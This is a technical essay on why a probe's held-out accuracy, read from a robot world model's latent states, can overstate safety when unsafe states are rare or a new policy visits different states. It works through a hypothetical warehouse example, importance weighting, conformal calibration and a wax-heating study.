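# Held-out probe accuracy when the policy changes and unsafe states are rare

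## World models, probes and the states they are tested on

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change under a given series of actions. Engineers use it for planning. A search procedure tries many series of actions in the model, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result. The model stores its predictions as lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, so researchers train a much smaller network, called a probe, to read facts such as "the robot is about to spill" from those numbers. They usually report the probe's accuracy on recordings held out of its training. Those recordings show the robot behaving as it did during data collection, and they contain few dangerous situations. A new controller leads the robot into other situations, where the reported accuracy may not hold.

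### A robot arm and its model

In OGBench-Cube, a standard simulated task, a robot arm must pick up a cube and put it down at a target. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for this arm whose only information about the scene comes from camera images. The model has two networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns a camera image oₜ into a latent state zₜ, a vector of 192 numbers that summarizes the scene at that moment. The predictor computes the expected next latent state from the current one and an action aₜ.

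zₜ = enc(oₜ)  ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Training needs only recorded images and actions, without labels. The objective has two terms, neither of which refers to cubes, heights or danger. The first is the squared distance between the predicted vector ẑₜ₊₁ and the vector zₜ₊₁ that the encoder computes from the actual next image, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. The second keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector, which would make prediction trivially easy.

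The hat over ẑ distinguishes imagined latents from observed ones. An observed latent is a state the model computes using a real, current observation, while an imagined latent is one it predicts without a new observation. Some encoders also take in earlier images and actions, and *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) includes this case in its general definition. The latent still counts as observed as long as the encoder's input includes the current image.

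Planning relies almost entirely on predicted latents. The planner of Maes and colleagues encodes the present image, then feeds each predicted latent back into the predictor until it reaches five steps ahead. For the Cube arm, it draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 30, draws 300 new ones around them, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. A single plan can involve 15,000 predicted latents and only a handful of observed ones. Small prediction errors add up along each sequence, so the planner predicts only a short way ahead and then starts again from a new image.

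### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose the arm has to keep its gripper below 9 centimetres once it holds the cube, a limit that *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) set for the same task. "The gripper is below 9 centimetres" is a safety predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the true state of the world. None of the 192 numbers in the latent state is labelled "height", so we have to test whether they contain the gripper's height.

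To probe a world model, a researcher freezes it so that it no longer changes, then runs recorded images through the encoder. The labels come from the true height at each moment, which is available in the simulator. The researcher fits a classifier from latent states to labels on one part of the recordings and scores it on the rest, the held-out set. The simplest classifier is linear: it multiplies each number in the latent state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The usual alternative is a small network with one or two hidden layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a follow-up to the original model, gives the standard interpretation that a linear probe measures whether the information is directly accessible, and an MLP probe measures whether it is present in a more tangled form.

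The LeWorldModel protocol is a good example of current practice, and several later papers copy it. Maes and colleagues train linear and MLP probes to predict physical quantities from single latent states. They report the mean squared error and the correlation r between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. These probes output a number, such as a position, and a threshold on that number turns it into a safety predicate. On the Cube task, the correlations for LeWorldModel were very uneven:

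| Quantity | Linear probe, r | MLP probe, r |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cube | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Position of the arm's end | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 |
| Rotation of the cube (yaw) | 0.062 | 0.164 |

A probe would thus have good information for evaluating a predicate about the gripper's height, but almost none for one about how far the cube has turned, at least in this model.

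The source of the held-out data matters as much as the score. Maes and colleagues recorded 10,000 Cube episodes with a scripted heuristic included in the benchmark, but they do not specify how they split the data for training and testing the probes. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) follows the protocol with 50,000 latents for training and 5,000 for testing. *PhyLatent* (2026) splits the data 70 to 30 by whole episodes, which is sensible because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, and a frame-by-frame split would let the probe succeed by memorising. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) also splits by episode, repeating the split five times, on replays of official demonstrations.

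In a split of this kind, the same behaviour produces both the training and the test episodes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider partly addressed this by probing world models on 1,000 fresh episodes from a random controller, chosen to cover many states. But they still fitted the probe on 80 percent of those episodes and tested it on the other 20 percent.

### What safety arguments take from the probe

Occasional errors do little harm when a probe is used only to study what a network represents, but they matter more when a safety method relies on the probe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative guarantees built from a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. When the world model is a learned network, applying the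 specification requires identifying which latent states are unacceptable, and a probe is the obvious candidate for doing this.

Nath and colleagues' planner relies on a small classifier to tell safe states from unsafe ones. They train it on frozen latents to give positive scores to allowed states and negative scores to violations. The planner then predicts a path through latent space and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to cover the world model's likely prediction errors. It accepts a path only if the classifier scores the whole tube as safe. They prove that, under their assumptions, the real latent states stay inside the tube with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee covers only the latent vectors, so whether the arm stays within its physical limit also depends on the classifier. If the classifier scores a gripper above the height limit as safe, the arm can break the limit even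 though the theorem holds. In their trials on the Cube task, the method kept the arm within the limit in 33 of 35 runs, far better than any method they compared it with.

Commenters on the LessWrong post about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discussed this weakness. A defender of the programme suggested training a black-box model to predict the variables that the definition of harm needs, which would make it easy to check whether the model predicts harm in a given scenario. A sceptic asked whether this would depend on how the model generalizes, since one can always train a model on the examples people can label to predict whether a diamond is still in its vault. The defender replied that the proofs would rely on the model only in situations "within the range of the training distribution in some sense", for instance where learning theory supplies a guarantee.

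The defender added an example from chess, where the rules are much easier to learn than good play. Positions that are unusual for a chess program therefore need not be unusual for a model of the rules. One could estimate the fraction of positions and moves on which the rule model errs, and then prove, relative to that model, that the program cannot lose within n moves. The defender conceded that some errors would remain and that the program might be targeting them.

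That concession seems to me the crux.

A bound on the fraction of errors depends on how the tested positions were drawn, and a program that searches for wins may end up in exactly the positions where the rule model is wrong. Chess is also an easy case, because the same rules hold on every square and in every game. There is no comparable reason to expect a probe fitted to low gripper positions to work on high ones. Nath and colleagues implement a version of the defender's restriction by fitting an ellipsoid around recorded latents and forbidding plans that leave it.

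### Policies and the states they visit

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a script, a trained network or a planner. The data-collecting policy is the one that produced the recordings. Each policy has its own state distribution, which is how often it visits each state, and these distributions can differ greatly. In the Cube trials of Nath and colleagues, with the same arm, task and world model, a planner without the height constraint broke the 9-centimetre limit in every run, while the constrained planner broke it in two of 35 runs.

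Policy shift is the change in state distribution when a different policy acts. The second policy may only spend more time in states that the first one visited occasionally, without reaching new ones. A state is out-of-distribution when it lies in a region that the training data cover little or not at all. A network's confidence is a poor guide in such regions. The defender in the *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thread listed familiar cases, including a network that was meant to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day, and an agent that was meant to collect coins but learned to go to the right. Both learned a pattern that fitted the training data as well as the intended one did.

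A safety filter replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action will lead to failure. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) describe the usual design in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The planner proposes an action, and the filter computes a danger score from the latent state and that action. If the score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy, such as braking, takes over. The filter has to look ahead because a fast-moving robot may be unable to avoid a collision well before it hits anything, so some filters learn a value for how close to failure the system will come. Accepting a dangerous action can cause an accident, and refusing harmless ones leaves the robot unable to finish its task. Designers often set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out scores to bound an error rate for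 new data of the same kind.

A filter cannot recover information that the encoder discards. Mootz and colleagues use a task in which a ball has to get past a block. They show two scenes that differ only in the block's position, and the same push is dangerous in one and safe in the other. An encoder that drops the block's position gives both scenes the same latent state, so every probe on that state must give the same output for both. A held-out score can expose this fault only if the held-out set contains both kinds of scene.

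Ensemble disagreement is a common warning sign of unfamiliar input. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then give them all the same latent state and action. Training pushes the networks towards the same prediction where data were plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out where data were missing. This spread is often measured as the variance across the networks. A small spread does not guarantee a correct prediction, because networks that learned the same false pattern will agree on the same wrong answer. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note more generally that such signals describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to how the task goes. Both sides in the LessWrong thread doubted that small ensembles help much.

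### How a good held-out score can mislead

When unsafe states are rare, a probe can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. If 5 of 1,000 held-out states are unsafe and the probe misses two, it misses 40 percent of the unsafe states, but its overall accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. Having few examples also makes it harder to fit the probe. In *PhyLatent*, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's Cube latents explained 74 percent of the variation in physical state with the full training set and 27 percent with a hundredth of it. That experiment reduced all states evenly, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens when one class is rare. Nath and colleagues avoided the shortage by placing the simulated scene in allowed and forbidden configurations and rendering equal numbers of images of each, which is much harder to do with a real robot and a real spill.

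The new policy may also visit states that the old one did not. When the held-out set comes from a careful script, the probe's score is an average over the heights, speeds and grips the script produces. If a new planner swings the cube quickly or grips it by a corner, that average doesn't measure the probe's errors in those states. More held-out episodes from the same script would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't measure those errors.

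Finally, probe accuracy is usually measured on observed latents, while a planner applies the probe to imagined ones. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, warn that a latent world model's predictions do not directly establish whether a robot will respect physical constraints, and they calibrate the error of the whole chain from imagined latent to predicted motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated the problem in CartPole, a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. They used the true state as the latent and added noise only to the predicted transitions. The probes still recovered the state perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the predictions drifted away from what actually happened and the planner's reward fell.

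## What a held-out score says about rare states and a new policy

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how rare unsafe states and a change of policy affect a held-out score. In this hypothetical example, a warehouse robot carries stacks of crates from the shelves to a loading dock. Its safety predicate is "the stack leans by less than 10 degrees", and a probe predicts whether it holds from the latent state of the robot's world model.

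### Accuracy and miss rate

Engineers record the robot while a cautious script drives it, and they hold out 10,000 labelled states. The stack leans too far in 50 of them. The probe flags 10 of these, misses 40, and raises 20 false alarms.

| True state | Probe answers "unsafe" | Probe answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe | 20 | 9,930 | 9,950 |

The probe classifies 9,940 states correctly, for an accuracy of 99.4 percent. A program that labels every state "safe" would classify about 9,950 correctly, for an accuracy of 99.5 percent. The probe misses 80 percent of the unsafe states, but those misses lower its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

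Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight. The probe correctly labels 20 percent of the unsafe states and 99.8 percent of the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 60 percent. The program that always answers "safe" gets 50 percent. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 10 out of 30, or 33 percent. An operator who stopped the robot at every alarm would stop it needlessly two times out of three and would still miss four out of five leaning stacks.

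Some researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the positive class that the classifier finds. *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score predictions of whether a simulated system would stay safe. The score depends on which class counts as positive. The warehouse probe's answers have an F1 score of 0.25 if the positive class is "unsafe" and 0.997 if it is "safe". Mao and colleagues use "safe" as the positive class. They also report the false positive rate, which in their setting is the miss rate, because a wrong prediction of safety is dangerous.

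### How many unsafe states a test needs

Suppose the engineers retrain the probe and it now flags all 50 unsafe states. Its true miss rate, m, could still be well above zero. If the states are independent, the chance of flagging all n unsafe states is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on m is the value that makes this chance 5 percent.

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the limit is 5.8 percent, so a probe that misses one unsafe state in 17 would pass this test about one time in 20.

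Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication absent from n operations may still have a risk of up to 3/n, provided n is above 30. Endoscopic surgery was booming at the time, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. For 50 cases, the shortcut gives 6 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage, for early clinical trials, of also working at other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for the 50 warehouse states rises to 8.8 percent.

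These limits fall slowly as the engineers test more unsafe states. To bound the miss rate at 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, they need about 3,000 unsafe states with no misses. If one state in 200 is unsafe, they have to label about 600,000 random states to find that many. One miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 unsafe states. The engineers could create unsafe states deliberately, but would have to correct for how they chose them.

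*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the 3/n rule because multiplying several such limits makes the result too pessimistic. If the engineers multiply an upper limit on how often stacks lean by an upper limit on how often the probe misses leaning stacks, the product is more cautious than 95 percent confidence requires, and they can't fairly compare it with a risk estimated in another way.

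The counts above are of independent states, and neighbouring frames of one recording are too alike to count separately. At ten frames per second, a stack that leans for one second gives ten frames, and the probe will tend to flag all ten or miss all ten. If the 50 unsafe frames come from five such incidents, the test amounts to roughly five trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 45 percent.

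Imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert's actions, has the same problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a guarantee for learning from a finite amount of data. They average the loss over each trajectory, and their error term shrinks with the number of trajectories, not with their length. They also trained a program to steer in a kart-racing game from a human's laps, each with about 1,000 data points. Adding more laps did not reduce the program's falls from the track, because most of the laps were very similar.

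### From the old policy's error to the new policy's

So far the script has been driving the robot. Let d_old(s) be the share of time the script spends in state s, and d_new(s) the share a new policy spends there. The state s is the true state of the world, including everything that affects the probe's input. Let err(s) be 1 if the probe is wrong in s and 0 if it is right. The probe's error rates under the script and the new policy are both sums over all states.

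E_old = Σ d_old(s) · err(s)

E_new = Σ d_new(s) · err(s) = Σ d_old(s) · [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · err(s)

The last expression is the old error with each state reweighted by the ratio in brackets. If that ratio never exceeds some number C, replacing it with C cannot make the sum smaller.

E_new ≤ C · Σ d_old(s) · err(s) = C · E_old

So the new error is at most C times the old one. The same derivation works for continuous states, with integrals in place of sums.

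In the warehouse, the script almost never uses the loading ramp. On the ramp the whole robot tilts and the stack leans too far, but the camera tilts too, so its image shows an upright stack. Suppose the latest probe is wrong in every state on the ramp and in 0.1 percent of states elsewhere. If the script is on the ramp in one state out of 10,000, the expected held-out error is

0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 100% ≈ 0.11%

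The new policy uses the ramp as a shortcut and spends 20 percent of its time there. The same probe then has an error of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20%

The ratio on the ramp is 0.2 / 0.0001, so C is 2,000. Multiplying the held-out error by 2,000 gives 220 percent, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The bound is exact only when all the errors lie where the ratio is highest. If the probe made no mistakes away from the ramp, its held-out error would be 0.01 percent, and 2,000 times that is 20 percent, its actual error rate under the new policy. The engineers may not see the problem in their data, because a held-out set of 10,000 independent states has a 37 percent chance of containing no ramp states.

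If the script never uses the ramp, the ratio there has a zero denominator and no C exists. Two probes that differ only on the ramp would get the same held-out score, even if one is always wrong there and the other is always right. Under a policy that stayed on the ramp, a probe's error could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, whatever its held-out score.

In reinforcement learning, the training of policies by reward, C is called the single-policy concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines it as the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data contain them. It is never below 1, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a value close to 1 means the data resemble those of a near-expert. Earlier theory used a stricter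 condition, a single limit on the ratio for every possible policy. Engineers who know which policy they will use need a limit only for that policy, but if an optimizer chooses the policy after the test, they need something closer to the stricter condition.

Good data cannot always keep C small. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that in the worst environments the all-policy coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the data distribution. A warehouse with 20 junctions in a row gives some idea of why. If the robot can turn left or right at each junction, and every route ends in a different place, there are about a million end points. If the data are spread evenly over them, each appears in about a millionth of the runs. A policy that always takes the same route has a ratio of about a million at its end point.

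Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the inputs follow a new distribution but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) credits the idea to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Mao and colleagues use the same definition for a safety classifier that works on a world model's predicted images, where the shift comes from distortions in those images.

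For a probe, it is safer to assume that the relation between state and label stays the same for true states than for latent ones. The true state determines whether a stack leans by 10 degrees, whatever the policy. But an encoder may give several true states the same latent state, as in Mootz and colleagues' example of two scenes that differ only in a block's position. Suppose an upright stack on the level floor and a leaning stack on the ramp share a latent state. Under the script, nearly all cases of that latent state are safe, but under the new policy many are unsafe. A ratio computed from latent states alone would give the wrong correction, because it would account for the change in how often the latent state occurs but not for the change in how often it is unsafe.

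### More unsafe states or different ones

A new policy may change only how common unsafe states are. Suppose the robot drives faster, so that stacks lean in 10 percent of states instead of 0.5 percent, but the mix of kinds among leaning stacks, and among upright ones, stays the same. The first warehouse probe still misses 80 percent of the unsafe states and gives false alarms in 0.2 percent of the safe ones. Its accuracy falls from 99.4 to 91.8 percent, while its precision rises from 33 to 92 percent because there are more leaning stacks for it to flag. Anyone who followed only one of these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the probe had become much worse or much better.

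The new policy may also change which unsafe states occur. Suppose 10 of the 50 leaning stacks in the held-out set lean because the robot braked hard, and the probe flags all 10. The other 40 lean because someone put a heavy crate off-centre, and the probe misses all 40. The 80% miss rate averages over both causes.

miss rate = (share from braking) × 0% + (share from off-centre crates) × 100%

A policy that brakes hard and refuses badly loaded stacks could bring the miss rate close to zero, while one that brakes gently and accepts every stack could bring it close to 100 percent. Either can happen without a change in the share of unsafe states.

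The bound with C also applies to the miss rate if C is the largest ratio among unsafe states only and both shares are computed within that group. This C stays at 1 if unsafe states become more common but their mix doesn't change. It is infinite if the new policy produces a kind of failure that the script never produced, such as a stack leaning because the robot clipped a shelf.

### How small differences between policies add up

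Engineers often change a policy slightly and expect it to visit much the same states. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used method of training policies in small steps, proves how far this expectation holds. The proof adapts an argument from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

Imagine running the old and new policies side by side from the same starting state, with the same random numbers for the policies and for the surroundings. In every state, they choose different actions with probability at most e. The chance that they agree for t steps in a row is at least (1 − e)ᵗ, and as long as they agree, both copies of the robot are in the same state. The chance that the copies have separated at some point within t steps is therefore at most

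1 − (1 − e)ᵗ

If two policies disagree on 1 percent of their choices (e = 1 percent), the chance that they have disagreed at least once is 10 percent after 10 steps, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. So the two policies may take the robot to quite different parts of the warehouse before it reaches the dock.

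The formula also implies that the probe's error at step t is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ higher under the new policy than under the old one. Unlike the bound with C, this one holds even if the new policy enters states that the old one never visited, because the formula limits how often that can happen. The bound is useful only for short runs or very similar policies. Ross and colleagues proved a version of it for a controller that hands over to an expert with a small probability at each step. They noted that their simplified form helps only when that probability is below one divided by the number of steps.

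The real drift can be much smaller than the limit. Two copies of the robot that pass a crate on different sides may return to the same aisle a moment later. The measure e can also exaggerate the difference between two policies. A policy that always drives 1 percent faster than the script never chooses exactly the same action, so e is 100 percent even though the robot stays close to its old path.

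The drift is worse when each mistake changes what the controller sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learned controller's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. If a controller picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states an expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps is at most εT². The limit is this high because the first mistake may put the controller in a state the expert never visited, and it may go on making mistakes from there. With ε at 0.1 percent and T at 100, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if the controller stayed in states the expert visits. Ross and colleagues cite tasks where this quadratic growth occurs in practice.

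When a probe is part of a safety filter, its output determines when the backup policy takes over, so its errors influence which states the robot reaches next. For instance, a false alarm might make the robot brake on the ramp, putting it in a state absent from the recordings. A probe used only for monitoring has no such effect.

Ross and colleagues saw this in games. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned controller often got stuck against obstacles because its training data contained no examples of getting free. More data from the expert did not help. Their method, DAgger, runs the learned controller, labels the states it reaches with the expert's choices and retrains on everything collected so far. In a kart-racing game, it produced a controller that never fell off the track after 15 rounds. The gain was smaller in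 a handwriting task, where the program's output could change only one of its later inputs, the previous predicted letter. DAgger reached 85.5 percent accuracy on this task, compared with 83.6 percent for training on correct previous letters.

### Reweighting the held-out errors

Engineers can estimate the new error, E_new, from the old data by importance weighting, which means multiplying each held-out error by the ratio d_new(s) / d_old(s) and taking the average. If the ratio is correct and the old data cover every state the new policy visits, the estimate is right on average.

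Sugiyama and colleagues proved this for cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. They tried it on a small problem, fitting a straight line to a curve, with 150 training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. They used cross-validation with and without the weights to choose among several fitted lines. The lines chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356. With the weights, the error was 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing with the test error itself.

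A weighted estimate that is correct on average can still be far off for any single held-out set. In the warehouse, each ramp state has a weight of 2,000 and every other state has a weight of about 0.8. The estimates average to the correct 20 percent over many held-out sets, but the engineers have only one set, and the number of ramp states among its 10,000 independent states varies by chance. There is a 37 percent chance that it contains none, in which case the weighted estimate is about 0.08 percent and the new policy looks slightly safer than the old one. One ramp state, which is equally likely, gives an estimate of about 20 percent, and two give about 40 percent.

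Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) analysed this problem in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. The uncertainty depends largely on the average of the squared weights, which is about 400 in the warehouse. A common rule of thumb divides the number of states by this average, so the 10,000 held-out states give an estimate only about as precise as one from 25 states recorded under the new policy. By one of the paper's bounds, the engineers would need about 1.1 million independent held-out states to be 95 percent sure that the true error is no more than five percentage points above the weighted estimate.

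The weights can grow without limit even when the two distributions are similar. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the example of two bell curves of equal width whose centres differ by a twentieth of their standard deviation. Their ratio is unbounded far from the centre, but this does little harm because both curves almost never produce such points and the average squared weight stays finite. Weighting works poorly when the old data are much more concentrated than the new. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the test data, and a weighted classifier still had an error near 50 percent after 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the spread, the classifier learned well.

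These results also assume that the ratio is known. In practice engineers must estimate it, which requires at least unlabelled states from the new policy. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating the two distributions separately and dividing one estimate by the other tends to work poorly. Shalizi considers estimating the ratio as hard as estimating a probability density, and therefore very hard in high dimensions. LeWorldModel's latent states have 192 dimensions. The ratio also matters most where the old data are sparsest.

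### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Suppose the warehouse probe gives every state a danger score. To set its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, the engineers first choose the miss rate α that they will accept. They collect N unsafe held-out states and order their scores from highest to lowest. They then set the alarm threshold at the score in position k, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

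and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 unsafe states and α at 10 percent, k is 46. The robot raises an alarm whenever a new state scores at least as high as the 46th of the 50.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new unsafe state with the 50 old ones by probe score, from highest to lowest. If all 51 are of the same kind, the new state is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions. It triggers the alarm if it takes one of the first 46, which has a probability of 46/51, or just over 90 percent. The guarantee holds even if the probe is bad, but the threshold will then be lower and there will be more false alarms.

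The formula also shows when there are too few unsafe states. If the engineers ask for a miss rate of 1 percent, k is 51 but there are only 50 scores, so they can keep the guarantee only by flagging every state. A limit of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 unsafe states. That is fewer than the 3,000 above because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set may give a threshold with a higher miss rate.

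*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) lowers the tolerated error rate, α, before setting the threshold, to guard against an unlucky set of examples. For 95 percent confidence, it subtracts √(ln 20 / (2N)) from α, where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, this lowers an α of 10 percent to about 6 percent. With 50, the correction is 17 percentage points, which is larger than α itself. An α of 10 percent requires at least 150 examples.

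The claim that the new state is equally likely to take any position assumes that the 51 states are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. States drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, but ten frames from one incident and an eleventh from another day are not, because the ten resemble each other more than they resemble the eleventh. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole trajectories, using the largest prediction error in each trajectory as its single score.

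A new policy breaks exchangeability even when every trajectory is independent, because the new state comes from a different distribution. In the warehouse, the 90 percent guarantee applies to the script's mixture of failures. Four of the 50 calibration states score below the threshold. If all four are stacks with off-centre crates, and the new policy produces mostly such stacks, the robot may miss far more than 10 percent of its unsafe states.

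Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. A simple program predicts the pedestrian's path but ignores the car's influence. Calibration sets the width of a tube around the predicted path so that the tube should contain the real path in 90 percent of runs, and the car plans to stay clear of the tube. When the researchers calibrated once and then let the car's plan change, the share of real paths inside the tube fell to nearly zero. The old tube had a radius of about 0.54, but the new plans needed one of about 0.78. The fall was probably so steep because the pedestrian's movements had little randomness, so a tube too narrow for one run was too narrow for almost all of them. Recalibrating after every change also failed at first, because each new tube fitted the previous plan. The share recovered only once the plans stopped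 changing much.

The damage depends on how strongly the policy affects what happens. In a second test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, one drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. The others behaved in much the same way whatever the drone did. None of the calibration methods led to a collision, including the one that calibrated only once, at the start.

One remedy is to weight the calibration scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) replaces exchangeability with a weighted version that allows the new data to come from a different distribution. The weights are the same density ratios as before, so engineers must again know or estimate them. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new distribution must also be fixed in advance and not depend on the calibration data. A planner that uses the calibrated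 threshold to choose its route violates this condition, because a different calibration set would have led it to different states.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several newer ways of dealing with that loop. Some methods repeat the calibration until the policy and threshold settle, but give no guarantee after each update. Others adjust the threshold while the system runs, but control only the long-run average error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead widen the tube before each update by the most that the change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path. In the car test, this kept coverage at or above 90 percent throughout. The method requires a first plan already known to be safe and a limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. It also relies on prediction errors changing gradually as the plan changes. The warehouse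 probe's errors change abruptly, because a detour of a few metres takes the robot onto the ramp, where the probe is always wrong.

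## Melting wax and pouring rice: a probe with 87 percent accuracy

The warehouse probe failed on the ramp because the camera tilted with the robot, so its images did not show the lean. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied hidden dangers of this kind on a real robot arm. In one task the arm must not overheat a pan of wax, but a colour camera cannot measure temperature. In the other it must not spill rice from an opaque bottle, but the camera images do not show whether the bottle is full.

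The wax task has what the researchers call an estimation gap, meaning that the robot's observations do not show whether it is violating the constraint now. The rice task has a prediction gap, meaning that a spill is visible once it happens but hard to predict from the earlier images. Each task had a second sensor that supplied the missing information, so the researchers could compare world models with and without that sensor.

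### Hot wax

The arm holds the pan over a hotplate, and the safety predicate is "the wax is no hotter than 72°C". A colour camera and an infrared camera are mounted on the arm's wrist. An operator steered the arm through 180 recordings in which it could move only up and down. A program labelled a moment unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image passed 0.75. The labels therefore come from the infrared camera, which the camera-only model lacks. Part of the wax has often visibly melted by the time the brightness passes 0.75, which gives the colour camera a late and unreliable clue.

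Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to the encoder's output for single images, using 40 recordings that the encoder had not seen in training.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.626 means that the colour-camera probe's accuracies on safe and unsafe states add up to 1.252. If most states are safe, the accuracy on safe states is between the overall 0.870 and 1. The accuracy on unsafe states is then between 0.252 and 0.382, so the probe misses between 62 and 75 percent of the moments when the wax is too hot. In a related test on held-out wax recordings, about 10 percent of the outcomes were unsafe. At that rate, a program that always answered "safe" would be right 90 percent of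 the time, more often than the probe.

The researchers used 80 percent of the 40 recordings to fit the probe, 10 percent to calibrate it and 10 percent, or about four recordings, to evaluate it. Frames from one episode are not independent tests, so if each of the four recordings contained one episode of overheating, even a probe that caught all four could have a true miss rate of up to 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The gap between the two cameras is wide enough to take seriously, but the test set is too small for the third decimal place to be meaningful.

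### The mutual-information bound

Mutual information measures how much an input X reduces the uncertainty about a label Y. When a share p of the states is unsafe, the uncertainty before anyone looks at an image is the entropy

H(Y) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With one unsafe state in ten, the label's entropy, H(Y), is 0.325 nats, using natural logarithms. Some uncertainty, H(Y|X), remains after looking at the image, and the mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X).

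I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Nobody can compute H(Y|X) directly, because it depends on the true probability of overheating given each possible image. The probe offers an estimate of that probability, Q(Y|X). For every held-out state, the researchers take the probability that the probe gave to the correct label and compute its negative logarithm. A probability of 90 percent costs 0.105 and one of 10 percent costs 2.30. The average cost is the cross-entropy H(P,Q). It exceeds H(Y|X) by the average mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and this mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative. So

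I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q)

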